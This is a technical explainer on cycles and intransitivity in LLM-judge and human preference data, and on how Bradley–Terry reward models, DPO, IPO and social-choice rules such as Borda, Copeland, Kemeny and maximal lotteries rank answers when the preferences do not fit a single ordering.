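Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but this result depends on counting ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences mostly cancel out when averaged over both answer orders, so many of its averages fall near 0.5 and count as ties. If averages near 0.5 aren't treated as ties, it forms about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues suspect that its remaining preferences come from fixed biases, such as favoring long answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

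Their "soft" measure compares the judge's probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, it predicts the result from the other two:

log-odds(A over B) = log-odds(A over C) − log-odds(B over C).

It then measures how far the prediction is from the judge's actual preference, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and averages the result over the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo scores 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26.

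As with HodgeRank's cyclic part, a high score doesn't imply a cycle. It can even result from a judge's confidence. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.99 each, these preferences satisfy strong transitivity but score about 0.13 (using natural logarithms), which is within GPT-4-Turbo's range.

### How much is due to position bias?

When all three models were close, swapping the order of the answers left all three of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts unchanged on only 217 of the 805 instructions. Its verdicts violated transitivity on one of these 217 instructions, compared with 67 of the other 588 (11%). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44%.

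Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause, because some violations remain on instructions where the order of the answers doesn't affect the judgment. One such violation in 217 instructions is weak evidence, though other prompts produced up to ten. Asking the judge to reason step by step raised the number of order-independent instructions from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of violations from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the range for ties.

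Giving the judge a checklist reduced violations only from 68 to 64, which could easily be chance. A similar idea worked better in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When judges first wrote their own criteria for a question, verdicts that depended on the order of the answers fell by 16%, and a measure of how far the judgements were from fitting any ranking fell by 11%. Feng and colleagues think that judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. A person who weighs several attributes can produce cycles in the same way.

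### Why does the baseline change the ranking?

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them, and any two rankings agreed on the places of 61% of the models on average. But when they averaged the preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. They found one only when they used a single comparison in a random order.

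The ranking can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. For all baselines to give the same ranking, preferences must be strongly transitive, meaning that a better model does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level in direct comparisons, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o only 68%, so a ranking based on Claude 3 Opus would put GPT-4-Turbo ahead. Chance probably explains some of the reshuffling, since a win rate from 805 instructions can be off by two or three percentage points.

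Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by Bradley–Terry scores. They tested this against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between models' answers. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964 and the Kendall correlation from 0.821 to 0.863. The Kendall figures imply that this many of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order, taking the human ranking as correct:

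| Method | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed baseline** | 35 | 17 |
| **Round-robin** | 30 | 13 |

Correcting for length therefore helped much more than dropping the baseline.

A round-robin averages over many opponents, so no single one decides the ranking. It doesn't make the judge more transitive, and for 20 models it needs 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues also propose Swim, which needs fewer pairings and is based on Swiss-style chess tournaments. A new model first meets a random opponent, then repeatedly meets the remaining model whose current Bradley–Terry score is closest to its own. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five pairings with Swim, and the final rankings match the human one almost as well as those from a full round-robin.

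### Few cycles, but many documents with one

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judge models compare eight systems' summaries of 30 articles, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across the judges, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle is less than 2% of a document's triples but enough to count the document as having a violation. Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate on coherence, 0.8%, or about 13 cycles among 1,680 triples, and these fell in 10 of the 30 documents. If every triple independently had a 0.8% chance of being cyclic, about 36% of documents would contain a cycle, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found.

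The share of documents with a cycle also depends on how many summaries the researchers compare. With only three per document, it would equal the share of cyclic triples. With all 16 systems in the original dataset, each document would have 560 triples, so the share would probably be higher still.

Some documents have far more cycles than others. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic. If cycles were independent, about 90% of documents would have at least one at that rate, but only 50% did. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Coin flips would give 14 on average, and the maximum is 20. Cycles also tend to come in groups because one surprising result can create several. If eight summaries are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, that result creates six cycles.

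Gupta and Kumar call the violations "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. Near-ties explain much of the pattern, since the 67% figure is for Llama on fluency and nearly all the summaries were fluent. Gupta and Kumar ran each comparison three times, so the two presentation orders couldn't be used equally often, and position bias may have added to the cycles.

They then reversed the fewest results needed to remove every cycle. For one judge, the repaired ranking agreed with people on one more of the 28 pairs of systems than a ranking by simple win rates did. For another judge it agreed on one fewer, and for the other two it agreed on the same number.

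Other measurements are in the same range. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for one set of GPT-4o judgements. A review of earlier work in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) finds that the rate varies by task and is higher for weaker judges. Most of these judges are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

### Does filtering out cycles remove mistakes?

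*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is a percentage of answers, not triples. The method draws an arrow between two answers to show which one won, or arrows in both directions if the verdict changed with the order in which the answers were presented. An answer counts as non-transitive if it belongs to a group of at least three answers, not all tied with each other, in which following the arrows can take you from any answer to any other.

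This makes high figures likely. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three answers count, although there is no cycle of wins. If seven answers are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven count, but only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) are cyclic.

Yu and colleagues attribute non-transitivity to ambiguous training pairs and use the same arrows to filter them out. Within each tangled group, they rank the answers by number of wins and discard judgements that contradict the ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data. They trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. Filtering reduced its non-transitivity from 64.3% to 50.5% but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

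People also checked the judgements. Agreement between annotators was 34.4% on the discarded data and 52.6% on the rest, and the judge agreed with people 51.2% and 80.6% of the time, respectively. These figures support the view that the discarded pairs were ambiguous, but they don't show that all the discarded judgements were mistakes. People may disagree because two answers are equally good, in which case little is lost by discarding the pair. They may also disagree because they want different things, and then the filter removes evidence that a single ranking doesn't suit everyone. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two cases, because real differences in taste should persist.

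*Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents another filter for cycles and acknowledges that the filter may remove valid preferences when cycles are genuine. Even a judge model's cycles may not be pure noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings, which could produce cycles as Condorcet's three raters do.

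Filtering out annotators can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see such inconsistency as a sign that many answers aren't real preferences, but the size of the change shows that developers shouldn't treat filtering as routine data cleaning.

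### How often do people form cycles?

Nobody seems to have a reliable rate for cycles in human preferences between language-model answers. To detect them within one person, researchers need at least three answers to the same prompt and a direct comparison of every pair, preferably more than once. To detect cycles that come from pooling, like Condorcet's, they need many raters for each pair. Most datasets offer neither:

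- **Public votes:** On Chatbot Arena, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes once, so no prompt has the three answers that a cycle needs.
- **Rankings:** Like ranked ballots, these can't show cycles in one person's own preferences.
- **Upvotes:** Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions. More than 95% come from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Every answer has a single score, so these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the readers think.

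Feng and colleagues come closest to the right design. They collect six answers to each question and compare all 15 pairs in both orders. They mainly test judge models, but they also recruited 20 graduate-level researchers to rate a sample of 50 questions. On the harder version, where one model wrote all six answers, reversing the order changed the human raters' verdicts on 33% of pairs, compared with nearly a quarter for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

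Feng and colleagues also calculate how many of the 30 judgements about a question would have to change to fit a ranking that allows ties. For people, the average was 6.5. If the verdict on a pair depends on the order in which the answers are shown, at least one of its two judgements has to change. People's verdicts depended on order for 33% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 5.0 of the 6.5 changes. The remaining 1.5 could involve cycles, inconsistent ties or both, so the average doesn't measure how often cycles occur.

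Such data are scarce partly because they take a long time to collect. On the harder questions, each comparison took people 10.4 minutes on average, so judging all 15 pairs in both orders would take more than five hours per question.

Comparing each pair once wouldn't be enough to show that a rater's preferences are cyclic, because cycles can also come from inconsistent choices. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A rater who had a fixed ranking but picked the higher-ranked answer only 80% of the time would be about as consistent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After comparing each pair once, that rater would produce a cycle in 16%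 of triples.

Researchers have claimed that cycles are common despite the lack of data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that human preferences "often exhibit intransitive, cyclic patterns". It supports this with older work, including Tversky's gambles, and tests its model of cycles on synthetic data. The 2025 paper on judging methods notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

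### Cycles between models on leaderboards

Leaderboards based on human votes can show cycles between models, though not between individual answers. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined seven datasets of human votes from Chatbot Arena and TigerLab, covering text, images, video and search. All seven had a Condorcet winner but violated strong transitivity, and four contained a cycle. Rankings based on human votes could therefore also depend on the choice of baseline.

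The cycles may well be due to chance. In the Arena data on image generation, model B beat D with probability 0.52, D beat C with 0.52, and C beat B with 0.51. Confirming just C's lead over B would take about 20,000 votes. Gharat and colleagues count any share above one half as a win, and in three of the datasets a pair needed only one comparison to qualify.

The evidence for Condorcet winners is stronger. Model A beat B, C and D with probabilities of at least 0.60, so the cycle didn't affect first place. If each pairwise result among eight models were a coin flip, there would be a Condorcet winner only about 6% of the time. But Gharat and colleagues used selected sets of models, such as those with published prices, so a full leaderboard might give different results.

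*Game Arena* (2026) shows how cycles can disappear as data accumulate. Its leaderboard ranks language models by their results in games, not by votes. Random samples of 1,000 games of Werewolf, a game of bluffing and deduction, contained about two cycles on average, but the full dataset contained none.

Chatbot Arena changes how often it selects each model as models are added and removed, so the votes for different pairs can come from different periods, visitors and prompts. Because averaging over these could itself create a cycle, more votes alone won't be enough to identify the cause of one.

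## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model learn from data that do not fit it?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces scores even when no scores can match the data. If people compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the items by their average probability of winning. A Condorcet winner can come second in that ranking even when the preferences contain no cycle, and comparing some pairs more often than others can change the order.

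### Predicted wins must equal observed wins

Suppose the data contain n(i,j) comparisons of items i and j, and i won a share p(i,j) of them. Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. This is the same as minimizing the usual loss for reward models. If item i's score rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate

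Σ_j n(i,j) · (σ(s_i − s_j) − p(i,j)),

where σ is the logistic function. At the best fit this rate is zero for every item, so

Σ_j n(i,j) · σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j n(i,j) · p(i,j).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item i, and the right side is the number it actually had. If soup A won 120 of its 200 tastings, the fitted scores must predict exactly 120 wins for A. The predicted number of wins against each opponent can still be wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

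When every pair has the same number of comparisons, n(i,j) drops out of the equation. The right side is then the sum of item i's probabilities of beating each opponent, and dividing it by the number of opponents gives the item's **Borda score**. The fitted scores put the items in the same order as the Borda scores, which can be shown by adding 1/2 to both sides for an imaginary match between the item and itself. The left side becomes f(s_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − s_j) over all the items. This function is the same for every item and always increases, so an item with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

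In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the condition on wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2023 what it implies for reward models. It also implies that on a leaderboard where every model meets every other equally often, Bradley–Terry scores put the models in the same order as their average win rates.

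### An even cycle gives equal scores

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each answer wins half of its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score, and the fitted model predicts a probability of 1/2 for every comparison.

In the next stage of training, the ideal final model weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x,y)/β), so equal rewards leave the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged. If the starting model produced A ten times as often as B, the final model will keep that ratio, which has nothing to do with the raters.

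With real data, the scores will rarely be exactly equal. If by chance A wins 70% of its sample comparisons with B instead of 67%, A's score will be about 0.09 higher than B's. With a weak penalty of β = 0.05, that gap multiplies A's probability relative to B's by almost six. A developer could easily mistake the result for a real preference.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this cycle to argue that a richer reward model can be worse. They divide the avoidable loss into two parts. The first arises because the model's internal representation doesn't distinguish some answers, and the second because no set of scores fits the preferences between the answers it does distinguish. A richer representation reduces the first part but can expose more cycles and so increase the second. In experiments on three preference datasets, their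 sum was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

But in their own example the total loss doesn't change. Equal scores give a loss about 0.057 higher per comparison than the true probabilities would (in natural logarithms). All of that excess counts as the first kind of loss if the representation merges A and C, and as the second kind if it separates all three answers. A richer representation can always give two answers the same score, so with unlimited data and a flexible final layer it can't do worse than a coarser one. Limited data or imperfect training therefore seems a likelier explanation for the experimental results than cycles alone.

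### A Condorcet winner can come second

Now suppose that A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99. A is the Condorcet winner, and there is no cycle. But A's Borda score is only 0.51, while B's is 0.74, the average of 0.49 and 0.99. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores put B 0.69 above A, and C 0.78 below A:

| Result | True probability | Fitted probability |
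|---|---|---|
| **A beats B** | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| **A beats C** | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| **B beats C** | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The model underestimates A's chance against B by 18 percentage points and overestimates its chance against C by the same amount. A's predicted total is therefore correct, as the likelihood condition requires, but the model predicts that B beats A two thirds of the time.

These probabilities violate strong transitivity, under which a lower-ranked item can't have a higher average win probability. If strong transitivity holds and every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model never puts a lower-ranked item above a higher-ranked one, even if its probabilities are wrong. All seven of Gharat and colleagues' datasets of human votes violate strong transitivity. Such violations can make the model put the wrong item first, though they don't always.

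### How do the sampled pairs change the ranking?

B owes its high score to its easy wins over C. If people rarely compare B with C, B has fewer of those wins, and eventually A overtakes it:

| Comparisons of B and C for every 100 of each other pair | Top item | Lead in score between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | B | 0.69 |
| **10** | B | 0.12 |
| **1** | A | 0.02 |
| **0** | A | 0.04 |

The order changes when there is one comparison of B and C for every 47 of each other pair. The preferences are the same in every row, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove the difference between the results.

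*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes how training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the true probabilities exactly, it is the closest model whatever the weights, and uneven sampling affects only how much data the developer needs. If none fits exactly, which model is closest depends partly on the weights.

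For language models, the proportions often depend on which answers a model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues show that if developers draw both answers in each comparison independently from the same model, the reward ranks answers by their probability of beating a random answer from that model. In the example, B gets the top score if C makes up more than about 2% of the sampled answers, and otherwise A does. Replacing a model that often writes C with one that hardly ever does could therefore reverse the ranking of A and B.

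### What do DPO and identity preference optimization change?

Direct preference optimization uses the same loss, with β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) in place of the reward. If the language model is flexible enough to reach the best fit, this quantity satisfies the same condition on wins and ranks answers in the same order as the reward does. Training on an even cycle therefore leaves the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged. In the example with a Condorcet winner, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 1,000.

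DPO also has a problem with one-sided results, which include every pair labeled only once. If one answer wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The optimal model under this loss never writes the losing answer, however large β is.

*Identity preference optimization*, or IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this problem. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give, its loss is

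(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) − 1)²,

where r again stands for β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Consider a pair in which the first answer wins with probability p, and let d be its lead in r. The expected loss is p(d − 1)² + (1 − p)(d + 1)², which is smallest when d = 2p − 1. IPO therefore tries to match differences in score to margins, whereas Bradley–Terry would match them to log-odds. Since a margin can't exceed 1, an answer that always wins gets a limited lead.

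Like HodgeRank, IPO finds the closest fit when no scores can match every margin. If both answers in each comparison come independently from a fixed distribution, the ideal model is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(2w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a random answer from that distribution. This is also the model with the highest win rate against the distribution, after a penalty of strength β/2 for drifting from the starting model. The win rate has a clear meaning whether or not the data fit a Bradley–Terry model, which is an advantage over DPO.

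But w(y) is the Borda score, so IPO ranks the answers the same way. B still beats A in the example, an even cycle gives three equal scores, and the result depends on which answers are in the fixed distribution. Methods that train a model against a changing opponent can give different results.

### When do rewards respect unanimous and majority preferences?

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by whether they meet certain conditions, or axioms, three of which are important here. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the scores give the same ranking. *Condorcet consistency* requires only that a Condorcet winner get the top score.

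A Bradley–Terry model that can give each answer any score satisfies Pareto optimality when each rater has a ranking and compares every pair. If every rater prefers A to B, then any rater who prefers B to C also prefers A to C. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other answer and wins their direct comparison, so it gets a higher score. The example with a Condorcet winner shows that the other two conditions can fail.

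Ge and colleagues (2024) found that even Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is *linear*, meaning that it is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Four answers are enough for this, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show. Here is a small example of the same kind, in which two thirds of raters care only about accuracy and the rest care only about politeness:

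| Answer | Accuracy | Politeness | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Q** | 1 | 31 | −0.02 |
| **R** | 10 | 10 | 0.45 |
| **S** | 90 | 0 | 0.86 |

Every rater prefers Q to P, because Q is both more accurate and more polite, but the fitted model gives P the higher reward. This happens because raters report only which answer they prefer, not by how much. R and S each beat P two to one, although S's lead over P in accuracy is nine times R's. A reward based mainly on accuracy would therefore put S much too far above R. The best fit gives accuracy almost no weight and counts politeness against an answer, since R and S are both much less polite than P. The difference between P and Q is too small to influence the weights enough to prevent this.

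More flexible rewards don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. However, their counterexamples need more answers as the model grows, with 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. For any fixed set of answers, a sufficiently flexible reward can score each one separately and avoid the violation. Developers also usually train the whole network, not just a final layer on fixed features, so we can't infer from the theorems how often real reward models override a unanimous preference.

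Changing the data can help a linear reward model satisfy Pareto optimality. The difference between two answers' features has a direction and a length, and longer differences affect the fit more. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, as long as the raters don't all have identical preferences. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Covering all directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even when the data meet both conditions, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

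#### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that every pair of answers gets exactly one label and that the model can give each answer any score. Each observed probability is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score depends only on how many others it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all the others, so it comes first, and if the labels form a ranking, the scores follow it. In these cases the best-fitting gaps between fitted scores are infinite, so in practice a penalty or early stopping has to keep them finite. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain why reward models work well despite the negative results.

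The guarantee applies to the labels, though, not to the population that produced them. If A beats each of B and C with probability 0.51 and B beats C with probability 0.99, one label for each pair makes A the sole top answer only 26% of the time. B comes first 49% of the time, and most of the remaining cases are cycles. A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of similar prompts offer the same kind of choice, the model in effect pools their labels, so the win rates it fits are again close to 0.51 and 0.99, and it returns to the Borda ranking.

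When several raters label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote and training only on its result. The scores then rank answers by how many others they beat (the Copeland score), which satisfies all three conditions if every rater ranks all the answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already use majority votes. But a vote among a few people can't reliably detect a small majority. With three raters per pair, the vote would favor A over B only 51.5% of the time.

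The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward and the data:

| Reward | Comparisons | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any score for each answer** | all raters, all pairs | yes | can fail | Halpern and colleagues |
| **Linear** | all raters, all pairs | can fail | can fail | Ge and colleagues |
| **Polynomial of fixed degree** | all raters, all pairs | can fail | can fail | Hollender and Kraiczy |
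| **Linear** | uniform directions, equal lengths | yes | can fail | Hollender and Kraiczy |
| **Any score for each answer** | one label per pair | can fail | yes, for those labels | Xiao and colleagues |
| **Any score for each answer** | majority vote on each pair | yes | yes | Xiao and colleagues |

When each pair has only one label, the failure of Pareto optimality is mostly a technicality. A single label counts as a unanimous preference, so any cycle of labels violates the condition.

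Ge and colleagues also designed a rule for linear rewards that satisfies both conditions in the table. The rule builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it goes through the remaining answers in order of how many others they beat and picks the first that a linear reward could place there without overriding a unanimous preference. This works only if some linear reward respects every unanimous preference, which they ensure by assuming that each rater's preferences follow a linear reward.

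*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption and adds a separate correction to each answer's linear score, keeping the corrections as small as possible. The corrected scores satisfy the conditions, but new answers have no corrections, so a developer can score them only with the linear part. On one real dataset, a version that also penalizes mistakes in the linear part produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

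### Should a 51% majority count as much as a 99% one?

Failing to choose the Condorcet winner isn't necessarily a mistake. A majority rule treats A's 51% wins as equal to B's 99% win over C, while a Borda score depends on the size of each win. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable in their setting. If two groups of raters want different things, the condition requires the reward to follow the first group completely when it makes up 51% of raters, and the second completely when the first group's share drops to 49%. In many applications, a compromise that shifts gradually with the size of the groups may be better.

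The example with a Condorcet winner can be read as an argument for choosing B as a compromise. If every rater has a fixed ranking, the three probabilities imply that about half rank the answers A, B, C and nearly all the others rank them B, C, A. Almost everyone therefore ranks B first or second, but nearly half rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the main attraction of Borda scoring is that it favors widely acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics object that it also favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

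A large majority doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference, however, because comparisons, like rankings, don't record how much better one answer is. Halpern and colleagues discuss a result by Gölz and colleagues (2025) that bounds how much average value can be lost as a result. Suppose each rater gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with log-odds η times the difference in value. When η is large, the worst-case ratio of the best answer's average value to the Borda winner's is at least about η and at most a constant times η². No method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Borda scoring is therefore not the safest rule in the worst case, but any rule based on such data can choose an answer whose average value is far below the best answer's.

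The argument for compromise also depends on what C is. Suppose C is a copy of B with an obvious typo. Nearly everyone would prefer B to C, and A would do about equally well against both, as in the example. Half the raters would rank A last, but only because C is so similar to B. The real choice would be between A and B, which A wins by 51 to 49, yet B would get the top score because so many raters preferred it to the copy with the typo.

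## What can replace the Condorcet winner when there is none?

When no item beats all the others, "best" needs another definition. Social choice theorists have proposed many, and they can disagree even about three soups. Suppose that 100 customers taste each pair. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 80 to 20. Six common substitutes give these results:

| Substitute | What it rewards | Result for the three soups | Always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one? |
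|---|---|---|---|
| **Borda winner** | a high average probability of winning | B and C tie | no |
| **Copeland winner** | beating many items, by any margin | all three tie | yes |
| **Smith set** | belonging to a group that beats every outsider | A, B and C | yes |
| **Random-walk winner** | beating items that are themselves hard to beat | B | not in the usual version |
| **Kemeny ranking** | agreeing with as many comparisons as possible | B, then C, then A | yes |
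| **von Neumann winner** | at least breaking even against every item | A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2, C with 1/6 | yes |

The **Borda winner** has the highest Borda score. B and C tie at 0.55, and A scores 0.40. Bradley–Terry scores put items in the same order as Borda scores when people compare every pair equally often.

The **Copeland winner** beats the most items. Each soup beats one other, so they all tie, however large or small their wins.

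The **Smith set** is the smallest group whose members all beat every item outside it. One always exists, because the full set of items qualifies if no smaller group does. In West Garioch's council election, the Smith set is the three candidates in the top cycle. The Smith set can narrow the choice and still leave more than one item, and in the soup example it includes all three soups.

The **random-walk winner** is the soup on which a customer who keeps switching soups spends the most time in the long run. From soup j, the customer moves to soup i with probability proportional to p(i,j), or stays with j, for which p(j,j) is set to 1/2. In the long run, the customer spends 37% of the time on B, 34% on C and 29% on A, so B wins. A win counts for more if the customer often visits the losing soup. PageRank applies the same idea to web pages, with links in place of wins.

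The usual version can miss a Condorcet winner because the customer sometimes moves to a soup that most people like less. Todd and Volić's BallotRank allows moves only to candidates that beat the current one, so anyone who reaches a Condorcet winner stays there. Adding occasional jumps to a random candidate removes this guarantee, but BallotRank with jumps still chose the Condorcet winner in every contest in their data that had one.

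The **Kemeny ranking** is the order that agrees with the most comparisons. The order B, C, A agrees with 190 of the 300 tastings: 70 between B and C, 80 between C and A, and 40 between A and B. The next best order is C, A, B, which agrees with 170. In a cycle of three, the Kemeny ranking disagrees with only the narrowest majority. Finding the ranking is much harder for larger sets, since ten items have 3.6 million possible orders and the general problem is NP-hard.

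The **von Neumann winner** is a lottery that chooses an item at random, with probabilities that give the chosen item at least an even chance against each item. Social choice theorists call it a *maximal lottery*.

### Why does a von Neumann winner always exist?

If w(i) is the probability of choosing item i, a von Neumann winner has to satisfy

Σ_i w(i) · m(i,j) ≥ 0 for every item j.

Dudík and colleagues show that some set of probabilities always does, by treating the choice as a game. Two cooks each pick a soup, at random if they like, without knowing the other's choice. A random customer then chooses between the two soups, and each cook wants the largest expected margin they can get. The game is *zero-sum*, because one cook's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both cooks choose from the same soups.

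John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that every such game has a value, v. The first cook has a lottery that guarantees an expected margin of at least v, and the second cook has a lottery that guarantees the first cook's expected margin is at most v.

Suppose the first cook copies the second cook's lottery. The expected margin is then zero, because the two lotteries are identical. The second cook's lottery keeps the expected margin to at most v, so v can't be negative. The first cook's best lottery therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every soup, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

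For the three soups, the weights are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. They break even against each soup:

| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 × (−0.2) + 1/6 × 0.6 = 0 |
| **B** | 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × (−0.4) = 0 |
| **C** | 1/3 × (−0.6) + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0 |

In a cycle of three, each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other* two. That margin is 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, and dividing each by their total of 1.2 gives the weights. With more items, linear programming can find the weights quickly.

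The weights don't measure quality. C has the biggest win of the three soups but the smallest weight. If C beat A by 90 to 10 instead of 80 to 20, C's weight would fall from 1/6 to 1/7 even though C had done better, and B's would rise from 1/2 to 4/7. A would be more vulnerable to C, so a cook would need more of B, which beats C.

### What happens when there are duplicates?

A *clone* is a duplicate of another item, such as the same soup under a second name. Clones are a practical problem for leaderboards because a company can easily release several closely related versions of a model (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*).

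Dudík and colleagues give an example in which a clone changes the Copeland winners. A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and all three also beat five weaker items. All three are Copeland winners, with a score of 6 each. If an exact copy of A is added, C beats the copy too and its score rises to 7. A, its copy and B each score 6, so C becomes the only winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. Counting the tie between A and its copy differently doesn't solve the problem, because B is still no longer a winner.

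The von Neumann winner assigns probability 1/3 to each of A, B and C. After a copy of A is added, A and its copy can split A's 1/3 in any proportion, while B and C keep theirs. The lottery still beats the copy with probability 1/2, because each option is as likely to beat the copy as it is to beat A.

Adding copies of an option also changes Borda scores and Kemeny rankings. In the example with 60–40, 70–30 and 80–20 splits, B and C tie on Borda score. Adding one copy of A puts C ahead, because C beats A 80–20. Adding one copy of C instead puts B ahead. Adding two copies of A moves C to the top of the Kemeny ranking, because a ranking with B first would contradict A's lead over B three times, once for each A.

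Khalaf and colleagues prove a stronger result that also covers inferior copies. If a copy does no better than the original against any opponent, adding it doesn't change the weights of unrelated items. Adding a copy that contains a typo therefore can't help the original answer, though it could under Borda scoring.

### Can the Copeland and Borda winner get no weight?

The definitions can disagree completely. Dudík and colleagues construct five items with these probabilities that the row beats the column:

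| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Items beaten | Borda score | Weight in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.44 | 1/3 |
| **2** | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.54 | 1/3 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.54 | 1/3 |
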